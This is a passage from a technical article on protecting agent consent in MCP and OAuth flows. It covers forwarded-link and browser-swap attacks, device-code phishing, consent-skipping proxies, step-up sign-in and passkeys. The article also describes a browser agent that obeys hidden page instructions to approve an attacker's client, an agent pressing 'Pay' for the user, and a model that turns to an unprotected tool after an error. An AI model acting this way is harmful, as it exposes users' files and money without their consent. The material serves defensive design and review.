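1. Alice asks her assistant to connect a bank. The server generates the address above and records that "xyz789" is Alice's request.
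2. Alice's client shows her the address. She copies it and sends it to Bob with a message such as "The accounts system needs you to reconnect your bank."
3. Bob opens the link, signs in at his bank and approves the access.
4. The bank sends Bob's browser to the accounts server with a code and "xyz789".
5. The server looks up "xyz789", finds Alice's request and stores the token for Bob's bank under Alice's account.

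Alice can now ask her assistant for Bob's transactions. If the access included payments, she could spend his money.

Bob could have fallen for this even if he was careful, because the page he saw was his bank's real page and named a service he really uses. Neither the accounts server nor either client was malicious.

The example in Barbettini and Dawson's proposal has the same kind of address, which leads straight to GitHub's authorization page. The example doesn't show a check that it is the same user when the browser comes back, so a server that copied it would need to add one.

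### Comparing the browser session with the user who asked

As a defence, the specification suggests first sending the user to a page on the server's own site, like the "connect" address in Maya's exchange. When Maya signed in to that site, it set a session cookie, a value that her browser returns with every request to the site. The server does the same-user check by using the cookie to find the subject of the person in the browser and comparing it with the subject in the access token that came with the tool call.

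| Who opens Alice's link | Subject on the link | Subject in the browser session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | u-41150 | u-41150 | Goes on to the bank |
| Bob, signed in | u-41150 | u-30877 | Refused |
| Bob, not signed in | u-41150 | none | Has to sign in, then refused |

The server has to run the check before it accepts any information from the page. If the page asks for an API key, for example, Bob shouldn't reach the box where he would type it.

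The check compares accounts, so the colleague using Maya's unlocked laptop passes it if her browser is still signed in, and only requiring a new sign-in could stop him.

Alice could also try to get Bob's browser signed in to the accounts server as her. The OpenID Foundation (2025) includes this in its model of attacks on sign-in, where a user is "tricked into logging in under the attacker's identity". If she succeeds, the two subjects match and the server lets Bob continue. The site's sign-in therefore needs its own protection against forged logins. Showing the account on the page, as in "Connect a bank to Alice Moreau's account", also helps because Bob might notice a stranger's name.

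### Forwarding the bank's address instead

Alice can get past the connect page by opening it herself. Her session matches, so the server generates a new state value and redirects her browser to the bank. She stops there, copies the URL of the bank's page and sends it to Bob.

Bob approves the access at his bank without ever visiting the connect page. The bank then sends his browser to the accounts server with the code and Alice's state value. If the server only looks up whose request the state value belongs to, it stores Bob's token under Alice's account, as before.

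For this reason, Barbettini and Dawson require servers to verify the user's identity "at the beginning and end" of the process. The final specification also requires that the user who started the request be the one who completes the authorization. But its worked example is easy to misread. It details the comparison on the connect page but leaves the rest to "a normal OAuth flow", and its diagram shows no check of the user when the browser returns. A server built exactly as the diagram shows will stop Alice's original attack but not this one.

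A properly built OAuth flow ties the state value to the browser that started it. The connect page sets a cookie with a random secret in it, and the server stores a hash of the secret next to the state:

```python
def connect(request):
    link = links.find(request.link_id)        # includes the account it was made for
    if signed_in_account(request) != link.account:
        return refuse()
    state, secret = random_value(), random_value()
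    flows.save(state, account=link.account,
               secret_hash=sha256(secret), minutes=10)
    return redirect(bank_address(state), set_cookie=secret)

def callback(request):
    flow = flows.take(request.state)          # works once, even if a check fails
    if flow is None or sha256(request.cookie) != flow.secret_hash:
        return refuse()                       # a different browser
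    if signed_in_account(request) != flow.account:
        return refuse()                       # a different user
    token = bank.exchange(request.code)
    bank_tokens.save(flow.account, token)
```

When Alice forwards the bank's URL, the cookie stays in her browser. Bob's browser reaches the callback without the cookie, so the server refuses the request before exchanging the code. The account comparison would also fail, because Bob's session is for u-30877.

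Storing the state on the server isn't enough to check that the user in the browser is the same user. One code file published on Glama has one function that creates a single-use state value lasting 600 seconds, and another that binds the value to the user's browser with a cookie. If a developer calls only the first function, the state value works in any browser.

| Where the server checks the user | Alice forwards the server's link | Alice forwards the bank's address |
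|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Bob's token goes to Alice | Bob's token goes to Alice |
| On the connect page only | Refused | Bob's token goes to Alice |
| At the callback only | Refused after Bob approves | Refused after Bob approves |
| At both | Refused before Bob reaches the bank | Refused after Bob approves |

A builder can try both attacks with two test accounts in two separate browsers.

Amazon's cloud service for agents checks the user's identity after the user has approved the access. According to AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding*, AWS then sends the browser to a page that the application's developer has to write. That page finds out who is signed in and passes the user's identity to AWS, along with an identifier for the link. AWS fetches the token only after this step. The developer must take the identity from the session in the user's browser and not from a copy stored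 elsewhere, because a stored copy could name the user who started the request even if someone else is using the browser.

Even if the end check catches both attacks, the check at the beginning has two uses. It stops Bob before he gives his bank's approval to a request he didn't make. It also covers pages with no return trip, such as a server's page where the user enters an API key directly. There, the server must verify the user's identity before it accepts the key.

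AWS's local development kit hosts the final page and completes the check for the developer, so a local test can succeed even if the application has no check of its own. The developer has to add one before deploying the agent.

### When the victim hands back the code

Alice can also start in her own browser, send Bob the bank's address, and persuade him to give her the address the bank sends him back to, which contains the unused code. If she opens that address in her browser, the cookie and the session are both hers, so the server stores Bob's token under her account.

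Connect2id's *Protecting OAuth code flows against browser-swap attacks* traces this method to a formal analysis commissioned by the OpenID Foundation in 2022. Primbs's *Browser-Swapping Attacks* later presented practical versions to the group that maintains OAuth. In December 2025, Push Security documented criminals using the method and named the attack ConsentFix. Victims saw a fake "verify you are a human" page and clicked through to a real Microsoft sign-in. After they signed in, the browser showed an error page, as the attackers intended, and the victims gave the attackers that page's address. The sign-ins looked legitimate to Microsoft.

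The attack works only if the code remains unused. In the example above, the server deletes the state as soon as any browser presents it. If Bob's browser reaches the callback, the server refuses him and Alice can no longer use the address. She therefore has to keep his browser from reaching the server at all, which is harder when the callback is an ordinary public website.

Connect2id concludes that OAuth has no reliable defence that works everywhere, and recommends reducing the risk. A bank can make its codes expire within 10 to 20 seconds. It can also return the code in a submitted form instead of the address, so that Bob can't copy it from his address bar. Browsers leave most cookies out of forms submitted from another site, so the accounts server's own check would fail unless it marked its cookie as allowed there (SameSite=None). Returning the code in a form doesn't work for desktop and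 mobile apps.

### One person with two identifiers

The same-user check compares two subjects from the same authorization server. It doesn't involve the bank, which might know Maya as customer 7714-C.

Norimatsu (2026), a maintainer of the sign-in software Keycloak, calls the result of the Alice and Bob attack "user swapping". To detect it directly, a server would have to check whether the token for the accounts server and the token for the bank belong to the same person. But the two organisations usually give one person different identifiers, so looking for an exact match fails. Norimatsu also warns that implementing the MCP side carefully may not be enough if the outside service's authorization server is implemented carelessly.

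Even without an attacker, the wrong bank account can end up under Maya's name. Suppose Tomas checked his bank account in her browser and is still signed in. Maya opens her link and passes both checks. She presses "Approve" without looking at the name on the bank's page, and the accounts server stores Tomas's token under her account.

Before saving the token, the server should ask the bank whose account it opens and show Maya the answer: "Connect the account of Tomas Berg, ending 5520, to Maya's books?" This is better than matching email addresses, because Maya may have given the bank a different address, and an outside service may let people enter an address without proving that it is theirs. After she has connected the right account, the server can record the bank's identifier next to hers. If a later reconnection returns a different identifier, the server should treat it as a new account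 and ask again.

### Servers without a web session

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have no website where users sign in, so they have no session cookie to compare. The MCP specification still requires the server to identify the person who opens the link, but lets the developer choose how.

For a remote server, the simplest method is usually to add a small web page that sends the browser to the authorization server where the remote server's users already have accounts. After the user signs in, the page receives a subject from the same issuer as the access token, so the remote server can compare it with the token's subject.

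A server that runs as a local program may have no user accounts. The Agent Client Protocol has a rule for a similar case, in which an agent's user hasn't signed in yet. The agent must tie the result to its original request and to the connection used for that request, for example by including an unguessable single-use value in the link, and must not apply the result to any other connection.

That rule prevents a mix-up between two connections. It doesn't stop Alice from forwarding her link, because Bob's approval would then go to the connection that requested it, which is hers. A program on her machine can reduce the danger by having the browser return to an address on that machine. If Bob opens the link on his computer, the program isn't there, so his browser shows an error page and leaves an unused code in the address bar. The ConsentFix attackers exploited this situation.

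### Links that an attacker can edit

A builder might put the user's identifier in the link, so that the page has something to compare:

```
https://accounts.example.com/connect?link=55&user=u-41150
```

Alice changes the last part to "u-30877" and sends the link to Bob. The page compares the identifier in the address with Bob's session, and they match. The server then stores the bank's token under Alice's account, which owns link 55.

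The specification requires the check to withstand this kind of editing. The link should contain only a long random code, which the server uses to look up the user in its own records. If Alice changes the code, it won't match any record. A server that keeps no records could protect the link's contents with an integrity code, as it does for the request state. The address the page redirects to next needs the same protection, because an attacker who could change it could send Maya from the genuine accounts site to a copy of her bank's site.

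The specification also bans personal information, such as email addresses, from these links. The links pass through the client, and copies can remain in logs and browser histories.

### Links that are already signed in

The Model Context Protocol forbids links that sign the user in to anything protected when opened, like the sign-in links some websites email to people. Such a link would spare Maya a sign-in page, but the client receives it before she does. A malicious client could impersonate her by opening the link itself and pressing "Pay" without showing her anything.

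A link like this would also defeat the same-user check. If opening Alice's link signs anyone in as Alice, Bob's browser gets a session for u-41150 when he opens it. The server compares the session's subject with the subject on the link, and they always match.

### Device-code phishing

Criminals already use Alice's method on a large scale against a different sign-in process, the OAuth device flow, which is designed for televisions, printers and other devices where typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, which the user enters on a sign-in page on a phone or laptop. Meanwhile, the device repeatedly checks with the authorization server and receives an access token once the user has approved.

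An attacker can run a program that poses as the device:

1. The program requests a code from the authorization server.
2. The attacker sends the code to Bob with a pretext, such as a shared document that he has to unlock.
3. Bob opens the real sign-in page, enters the code and completes any second step, such as approving a prompt on his phone.
4. The attacker's program receives tokens for Bob's account.

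In the device flow, the attacker, like Alice, starts a request and has someone else finish it. The accounts server had a record that Alice started her request, so it could compare her subject with Bob's. The authorization server in the device flow has no subject to compare, because nobody has signed in on the device yet. The attacker also doesn't need an account on the service, and he receives the tokens himself, whereas Alice could only use Bob's token through the accounts server.

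Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) reported attacks of this kind on governments, charities and companies since August 2024. In 2026, Microsoft described a wider campaign that used AI to write emails suited to each victim's job, including fake invoices. Device codes expire after 15 minutes, and in older attacks many victims opened the email too late. In the newer campaign, the attackers requested a code only when the victim clicked the link, so the 15 minutes started then. Their page often copied the code to the clipboard, so victims who were already signed in only had to paste it and confirm. The attackers then searched the mailboxes of people with financial authority for wire transfer details and unpaid invoices.

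Microsoft's review of email attacks in the first quarter of 2026 found that device-code phishing had not yet reached the scale of the main trends. It is becoming easier, though. In May, the FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned about a subscription kit, first seen in April, that gives less skilled criminals ready-made lures and token capture.

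The FBI advises organisations to find out who depends on the device flow and block it for everyone else, and Microsoft recommends blocking it wherever possible. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026) is the internet standards body's guidance, published in August. It says that anyone building a process that spans two devices must first assess the risk of this kind of phishing, and should avoid such a process if they can't reduce the risk enough. They should also check, if possible, that the two devices are near each other, for example over Bluetooth, so that an attacker in another country can't use a code that he emails to Bob. Comparing network addresses is a weaker test, because the attacker can use a VPN to appear to be on Bob's network.

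Kasselman and colleagues also advise against using a cross-device process when everything happens on one device. Maya's client and browser are both on her laptop, so the client should sign her in with an ordinary redirect. An agent on a remote machine with no browser is more like the television. If its owner has to allow the device flow for it, the exception should cover only that agent, not the whole company.

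The 2026 campaign also shows that an expiry time does little to protect a URL-mode link. AWS's links last 10 minutes, but Alice could set up a page that makes her client call the tool when Bob clicks, then sends him a link that is only a second old. Short lifetimes help against someone who finds a link later in a log or an old message. To stop a live attacker, the accounts server needs the same-user check. This check works even when the user changes devices. If Maya opens her link on her phone, she signs in there, and the server compares the phone's session with u-20931. She then has to complete the whole bank flow in the phone's browser, because that browser has the cookie.

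## When a browser recognises the user but does not show what they agreed to

A browser can pass the same-user check even when its user never agreed to the request. Maya's session is genuine and the request comes from her own laptop, but the page may have reused an earlier answer instead of asking her, her employer may have answered for her, or the agent may have pressed the approval button.

### One identity for many clients

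Maya's company keeps its files with an online storage service. A separate documents server lets agents reach these files by turning tool calls into requests to the storage service. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this kind of server a proxy.

The proxy takes part in two OAuth sign-ins. In the first, it acts as an authorization server and issues codes and tokens to Maya's assistant. In the second, it is a client of the storage service and always uses the same identifier, "docs-proxy", whichever assistant made the request. The storage service may have no way to register each assistant separately.

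The assistants register with the proxy instead. In dynamic client registration, a program sends a name and a redirect address, where authorization codes will be delivered, and receives its own identifier. Any program can register under any name.

On Monday, Maya connects her assistant, which has registered as "c-101". The proxy sends her browser to the storage service, where she signs in and approves access for docs-proxy. The storage service sets a consent cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask about docs-proxy again. This cookie can cause harm because docs-proxy represents more than one application.

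### Following the code to the attacker

On Tuesday, an attacker uses that cookie:

1. He registers a program with the proxy under the name "Desk Assistant" and gives a redirect address on his own site. The proxy assigns it the identifier "c-202".
2. He sends Maya a link to the proxy's authorization page:

```
https://docs.example.com/authorize?client_id=c-202
    &redirect_uri=https://attacker.example/callback
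```

3. Maya clicks it. The proxy redirects her browser to the storage service and identifies itself as docs-proxy.
4. The storage service finds the consent cookie, skips its consent screen and sends the browser back to the proxy with a code.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for a token for Maya's files. It then creates its own code for c-202 and sends her browser to attacker.example with it.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token.

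He can now call the documents server's tools as Maya, including those that read her files.

The storage service and the proxy both identified Maya correctly, but nobody asked her anything. The same-user check doesn't help because the browser does belong to the account holder. PKCE, which MCP requires clients to use, doesn't help either. With PKCE, a client sends a hash of a secret when it asks for a code and reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so a thief can't use a code that another client requested. Here the attacker's own program made the request, so it knows the secret.

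The proxy is another confused deputy, like the misled agent.

According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, the attack requires four conditions: a fixed identifier at the outside service, clients that register themselves, a consent cookie, and a proxy without its own consent page. The proxy's builder can't remove the outside service's cookie and may have no alternative to the fixed identifier, so the dependable fix is to add a consent page to the proxy.

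The July version of the Model Context Protocol deprecated dynamic registration, but it still works for now. Its replacement is the client metadata document, a file that the client publishes at a web address. The address is the client's identifier, and the file lists the client's name and redirect addresses. An attacker can publish such a file on their own domain, so a proxy that accepts any client still needs the consent page.

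Metadata documents make it harder to pose as a client that receives its codes on its own website. Desktop clients often receive codes at "localhost", an address on the user's own machine, where another program could be listening. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that the documents can't by themselves prevent impersonation of these clients. Authorization servers must show the host name of the redirect address, and should add a warning if a client uses only localhost addresses.

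### Asking about each client

Before it sends Maya to the storage service, the proxy should show its own page:

> Allow "Desk Assistant" to read your files at the storage service?
>
> Access will go to: https://attacker.example/callback

The Model Context Protocol requires the consent page to show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. The address is the most useful of these because the attacker chose the name.

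The proxy then records which clients each user has approved. Maya's approval of c-101 doesn't cover c-202, so when she follows the attacker's link, the proxy asks for her approval. The proxy may not know who Maya is at this point, because the storage service signs her in, so the proxy may keep the record in a protected cookie in her browser. The cookie must name the approved client, because recording only that "this user has consented" would leave the proxy with the same flaw.

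An attacker can try to get around the page in several ways:

| What the attacker tries | What stops him |
|---|---|
| A link with his own client, c-202 | Maya hasn't approved c-202, so the proxy asks her |
| A link with c-101 and his own redirect address | The address doesn't match the one registered for c-101 |
| A page on his site that submits the approval form | The form needs a random token that his page can't read |
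| The consent page in an invisible frame on his site | The proxy tells browsers not to display the page in a frame |
| A link that goes straight to the storage service | The browser has no state cookie, so the proxy rejects the returning code |

Once the proxy remembers approvals, it must also check the redirect address. Otherwise, the attacker could use c-101, which Maya has already approved, and have the code sent to his site. The proxy must compare the whole address exactly, because a pattern such as "any page on example.com" might include a page that forwards visitors elsewhere. This check wouldn't stop the original attack, because there the attacker registered the redirect address himself.

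The last row depends on when the proxy sets the state cookie. When the browser returns from the storage service, the proxy compares the state value in the address with the one in the cookie. If the proxy set the cookie while displaying the consent page, Maya's browser could pass this check before she made a decision. An attacker who knew the value, perhaps because the proxy reused one from his client, could then make her browser bypass the consent page. The proxy must therefore generate its own random value and set the cookie only after she approves.

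Cloudflare, which offers tools for building these servers, also tells developers of proxies to show their own consent dialog before sending users on. Maya's consent on that page covers access to her files in general, not the reading of any particular file.

### When the employer decides

Some companies remove the consent page. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a company's identity provider, the service its staff use to sign in, decide which clients may connect to which servers. According to SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, the extension became stable on 18 June 2026.

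At Maya's company it would work like this:

1. Maya signs in to her assistant with her work account, and the client receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the accounts server.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy, for example that Maya is in the finance group and that the company has approved this assistant.
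4. It issues a signed grant, which the client exchanges for an access token at the accounts server's authorization server.

The grant's format comes from an internet draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. The main contents of Maya's might be:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example/",   // her employer
  "sub": "maya-0417",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com/",       // who may accept the grant
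  "client_id": "desk-assistant",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:pay",
  "auth_time": 1791363600,                   // 09:00, Maya signed in
  "iat": 1791363600,                         // 09:00, grant issued
  "exp": 1791363900                          // 09:05, grant expires
}
```

The authorization server still applies its own rules and may narrow or refuse the access. It also has to match "maya-0417" at her employer to account u-20931.

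The argument for this arrangement is strong. Model Context Protocol maintainers report that repeated consent prompts are among the biggest problems for companies that connect many servers. In SlashID's example, an employee with ten servers goes through ten sign-ins and ten prompts before doing any work. This arrangement lets an administrator approve a server once, keep one record of who has access, and revoke access when someone leaves. Staff also don't choose an account while connecting, so they are less likely to connect a personal one by mistake.

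It also removes a page that attackers could trick Maya into approving. Her employer may be the right party to ask, since the files and money belong to the company. For consumer applications, the Model Context Protocol documentation still recommends letting each user decide.

Adoption is at an early stage. Model Context Protocol maintainers named Okta as the first supported identity provider, with Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients and Figma, Linear and Supabase among the servers. Atlassian described its support as a private beta, in which it still issues its own limited tokens after checking the employer's grant.

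The draft by Parecki and colleagues recommends the method only for clients that can protect a credential of their own, which programs installed on users' laptops usually can't. It advises other clients to send the user to an ordinary consent page.

### What the employer hasn't decided

The grant allows desk-assistant to pay invoices for Maya. It doesn't specify Norte, invoice 4417 or 1,850 euros, because the client can request it before anyone has mentioned a payment. Babu points out in *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action* that the company's policy runs only when the client obtains the grant. The identity provider doesn't see the later tool calls. If a server has one permission for both changing and deleting customer records, the administrator can't allow one and forbid the other.

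Babu works for SecureAuth, which sells software that checks individual actions, and SlashID sells software that detects misuse. Both have a commercial reason to stress the gap, but the fields in the grant support their point. The draft allows a grant to carry more detailed limits than scopes, so a company could perhaps cap the size of payments, but a cap wouldn't show that anyone wanted a particular payment.

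An access token can keep working after an administrator revokes an employee's access at the identity provider. SlashID gives the example of a token issued at 14:02, which still works after access is revoked at 14:05 unless the server has some other way to detect the change. The Model Context Protocol documentation says that revocation takes effect immediately, which is true of new grants. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts 300 seconds and the access token lasts 86,400 seconds (24 hours).

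Those numbers are examples, and each authorization server sets its own token lifetime. Short-lived tokens are less inconvenient here than with ordinary consent, because the client can get a new grant without showing Maya a page. The accounts server's builder could ask for tokens that last ten minutes, so that revocation takes effect within that time. Like a refreshed token, a new one still wouldn't show that Maya was present.

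The server's own prompt about each payment therefore matters more under this arrangement. Maya may not know that her assistant can pay invoices, because she never saw a page that said so.

### When the agent operates the browser

Some agents use a web browser directly to read pages, fill in forms and click buttons. If the agent works in Maya's usual browser, it also has her signed-in sessions. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that when the agent Gemini Spark uses the local browser, it can reach all the sites the user can, including those where the user is signed in.

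Suppose the accounts server sends Maya to its payment page in URL mode. The page finds her session cookie, confirms that the link was for u-20931, and shows the amount, the payee and the bank account. The agent, whose task is to get the invoice paid, clicks "Pay". The server receives:

```
POST /payments/Kd82mVtQ/approve HTTP/1.1
Host: accounts.example.com
Cookie: __Host-session=7hQ2xN

decision=pay
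```

Maya's own click would have produced the same request. Timing is as weak a clue here as it was for form replies, and pointer movement is also a weak clue because software can produce it.

URL mode is supposed to keep the page away from the client and the model. If the client controls the browser, though, the page is effectively in-band, because the question and the answer both pass through the client again.

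Asking for Maya's password again may not make her enter it herself. With the user's permission, Google's agent can sign in through Google Password Manager, and Chrome keeps a list of the sites where the user has allowed this. Password Manager doesn't share the password with Gemini, but a new sign-in to the accounts server is no longer proof that Maya typed something.

The agent can also defeat the proxy's consent page. A website might contain hidden instructions to open the attacker's link and press "Allow". If the agent followed them, the proxy would show its question about c-202, the agent would answer it in Maya's session, and the proxy would record that Maya had approved the attacker's client.

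### What browser makers hand back to the user

Google and OpenAI both describe points at which their agents stop and involve the user. The safeguards differ in who ends up pressing the button on the page:

| What the browser does | Who presses "Pay" |
|---|---|
| Asks Maya to take over | Maya |
| Asks Maya for permission, then continues | The agent |
| Makes sure Maya is watching | The agent |
| Works without her existing sessions | Nobody, until someone signs in |

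Google says that Gemini in Chrome "may ask" the user to take over to finalise a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. It also "aims to ask" for confirmation before submitting a web form or changing the user's data, which would presumably include pressing "Allow" on a consent page. This wording does not guarantee that the agent will always stop to ask.

One of Google's checks is firmer because hidden text can't override it. 9to5Google reports that Chrome compares sites with a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and requires confirmation before the agent visits a listed site. But the list protects only the sites on it, and a small company's accounts server may well be missing. For purchases and payments in general, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or leave the step to the user.

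OpenAI relies partly on supervision by the user. *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* says that the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. Users can also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies and isn't signed in to any account without specific approval. In that mode, the page on the accounts server would find no session and ask for a sign-in.

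When Atlas launched in October 2025, Willison objected that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. OpenAI's head of security published a fuller explanation the next day. Willison's objection was a first impression rather than a test result, but watching is a weak form of consent in any case. Maya has to notice the wrong amount and stop the agent before it clicks, whereas with an ordinary button nothing happens until she presses it.

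Both companies acknowledge that their safeguards leave some risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" for certain sites, then warns that these measures don't eliminate all risks. The companies' descriptions also cover intended behaviour, not how often an agent actually stops. An ordinary browser request to the accounts server doesn't show whether Maya took over, gave permission, watched or was out of the room.

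### Questions for reviewing a consent page

**Does each client get its own consent page?** The reviewer registers two test clients with different redirect addresses, approves the first, and opens the second client's authorization link in the same browser. If the browser reaches the second client's redirect address without asking the user to approve that client, the server has the confused-deputy flaw. The reviewer should then try the first client's identifier with the second client's redirect address, which the server must refuse. Employer-managed authorization has no consent page to test, so the reviewer should check the administrator's list of approved clients.

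One way to check whether a page names the action is to write the log entry that a yes would justify. A consent page for Desk Assistant supports "Maya allowed Desk Assistant to read her files", and an employer's grant supports "Company policy allowed desk-assistant to act for Maya". Neither supports "Maya approved €1,850.00 to Norte Ltd", which requires a page that showed her the amount and the payee.

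**Can the agent press the button?** The reviewer can set up a copy of the page with a test account and no real money, sign in, and ask a browser agent to finish the payment. In some runs, the reviewer should tell the agent to approve the page on the user's behalf, since impatient users will give that instruction. Even if the agent stops in all twenty of twenty runs, the formula used earlier for altered requests shows that it could still press the button up to about 14% of the time, and the next version of the browser may behave differently. If the agent presses the button even once, the payment needs a proof that software in the browser can't supply.

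## Checking the person again at the moment of the action

Before it pays Norte, the accounts server can require Maya to prove her identity again. Requiring a fresh or stronger sign-in before a sensitive action is called step-up authentication. A colleague at her unlocked laptop can press any button she could, but he probably can't enter her PIN or supply her fingerprint.

### Refusing the call until the user signs in again

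Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a standard way for a server to make this demand. Suppose Maya signed in at 09:00 and asks for the payment at 14:00, and the accounts server wants a passkey sign-in no more than five minutes old:

1. The client sends the tool call with the 09:00 token.
2. The server refuses the call and states what kind of sign-in it needs.
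3. The client opens the authorization server's page in Maya's browser and passes on those requirements.
4. Maya signs in, and the authorization server issues a new token that records when and how she did so.
5. The client repeats the call with the new token.
6. The server checks the time and method, then continues.

The refusal in step 2 looks like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
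  error_description="Sign in again to make this payment",
  acr_values="passkey", max_age="300"
```

The "max_age" value is the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a sign-in prompt. The "acr_values" field lists the acceptable kinds of sign-in, called authentication contexts. There is no universal ranking of sign-in methods, so the two servers have to agree on names such as "passkey".

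Both parameters come from OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer on top of OAuth that Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues set out in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (2023). The client copies them into the address it opens, along with the usual redirect and PKCE values, which this example leaves out:

```
https://login.example.com/authorize?client_id=desk-assistant
    &response_type=code&scope=invoices:read%20invoices:pay
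    &acr_values=passkey&max_age=300
```

If Maya signs in at 14:01, the new token contains:

```jsonc
{
  "sub": "u-20931",
  "auth_time": 1791381660,   // 14:01, Maya signed in
  "acr": "passkey",          // how she signed in
  "exp": 1791382260          // 14:11, token expires
}
```

The server accepts the repeated call if "acr" is "passkey" and "auth_time" is at most 300 seconds ago. It should reject a token that lacks either field. It also has to check the subject again, because the person at the laptop might have signed in to a different account.

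If Maya has no passkey, the authorization server should return the error "unmet_authentication_requirements" instead of a token. Otherwise the client could keep fetching tokens that the accounts server rejects.

Some developers send "prompt=login" to force a new sign-in. The request passes through the user's browser, so the colleague could delete that parameter from the address and continue with Maya's existing session. Cain (2019), in *When You OIDC, use max_age=0 to Force Re-Auth*, recommends "max_age" because the authorization server must then report the sign-in time, which the application can check. If the colleague deleted "max_age", the new token would still show 09:00 or no sign-in time, and the application could reject it in either case.

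A limit of 300 seconds doesn't always produce a new sign-in. If Maya had signed in at 13:58, the authorization server could have issued the token without prompting her. A limit of zero forces a prompt, but the accounts server can't require the sign-in to be zero seconds old, because some time always passes before the token arrives. Instead, it can ask Maya about the payment first, record the time of the question in the request state, require a sign-in when her answer comes back, and accept any sign-in later than the question.

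### What the client can do with a fresh token

Norte doesn't appear on the sign-in page, so a dishonest client can give Maya a false reason to sign in again and then misuse the new sign-in, as it can with a one-time code. The server can limit the damage by accepting each sign-in for only one payment, but the client still chooses which payment.

A hostile server could misuse challenges to make sign-in pages appear, and Bertocci and Campbell warn clients and authorization servers to consider this. They also point out that demanding a stronger sign-in from only some users can show an attacker which accounts have more privileges.

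The more immediate problem is that many agent clients can't handle the challenge. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) reports that most MCP clients handle the refusal that starts a first connection, but very few handle a later demand for a new sign-in. The others pass the model a generic error, and the model responds with an apology and tries something else, perhaps a similar tool that the builder forgot to protect. WorkOS gives no count of clients, so builders should test the clients they need to support. WorkOS also acknowledges that its own product doesn't document "max_age" as a parameter at the address where MCP clients sign in.

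### What a passkey signs

A passkey holds a private key that signs a server's random challenge. In W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind passkeys, the browser and the device each contribute to the signed data. If the accounts server asks for the passkey on its own page, the browser prepares this:

```json
{
  "type": "webauthn.get",
  "challenge": "k3VwP0sXr9...",
  "origin": "https://accounts.example.com"
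}
```

The device, which may be a phone, a USB security key or a chip in the laptop, adds 37 bytes: a 32-byte hash of the site's domain, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter. It then signs its own data together with a hash of the browser's data:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(\text{device data} \;\Vert\; \text{SHA-256}(\text{browser data})\big)$$

A fake page can't collect a usable signature because the signature is tied to the site's address. Suppose an attacker sends Maya to "accounts-example.com". The browser gives the device that domain, and the device has no passkey for it. Even if the device signed something, the signed data would contain the wrong domain. A password lacks this protection because Maya can type it into any site.

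The builder chooses which domains a passkey works on. A page at "accounts.example.com" can register one for that exact domain or for "example.com", which would also cover "login.example.com" and any forgotten test site under that domain. The server should therefore check the full origin as well as the domain hash.

This protection depends on the browser reporting the address correctly. It also doesn't help when an attacker forwards a link to the genuine site, as Alice did to Bob. Bob's passkey works there because the page is real, so the server still needs the same-user check.

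### The two flags

The flags byte shows what the device required before it signed:

| Flag | What it means | Could the lunchtime colleague produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| User present | Someone touched the device or made a similar gesture | Yes, if Maya left a security key plugged in |
| User verified | The device accepted a PIN, fingerprint, face or similar check | Only if he knows her PIN or the device accepts his own fingerprint |

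A server that wants the stronger check has to request it and then confirm that it happened. The default setting is "preferred", which lets a device that can't verify the user sign after a touch alone. For a payment, the page should set user verification to "required", and the server should check the answer:

```python
browser = parse_json(browser_data)
flags = device_data[32]

require(browser["type"] == "webauthn.get")
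require(browser["challenge"] == saved_challenge)      # accepted only once
require(browser["origin"] == "https://accounts.example.com")
require(device_data[:32] == sha256("accounts.example.com"))
require(flags & 0x01)                                 # user present
require(flags & 0x04)                                 # user verified
require(valid(public_key, signature, device_data + sha256(browser_data)))
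```

User verification takes place on the device, and the server never receives the PIN or fingerprint. It receives confirmation that someone passed the device's check, but not which person did. W3C notes that several people may have enrolled fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN. If Maya's partner can unlock her phone, he can probably use her passkeys.

The flag is also only as trustworthy as the device that set it. A program that imitates a security key could set both flags without asking anyone. When a user registers a passkey, the server can request attestation, a signed statement about the make and model of the device. A company that issues security keys to its staff could accept only those models.

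Neither flag shows that Maya read or understood the payment. The standard describes the signature as an assertion that the user "has consented to a specific transaction", such as a purchase, and defines consent as including "reading and understanding prompts". But a device can detect a touch or compare a fingerprint, and it can't measure understanding. Maya could put her finger on the sensor just to dismiss a dialog box, and the server would still receive two correct flags and a valid signature. The signed data above also doesn't contain the amount or the payee. Including these details would connect the signature to one payment, though it still wouldn't show that she had read them.

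### Asking on a second device

The accounts server can also reach Maya without using her laptop. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the "client" is whichever program asks for the check, which in this case is the accounts server. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe the exchange, which would go like this for Maya:

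1. The accounts server contacts the authorization server directly, proves its own identity and names the user it wants to check.
2. The authorization server returns an identifier for the request and sends a prompt to Maya's registered phone.
3. She signs in on the phone and approves or refuses.
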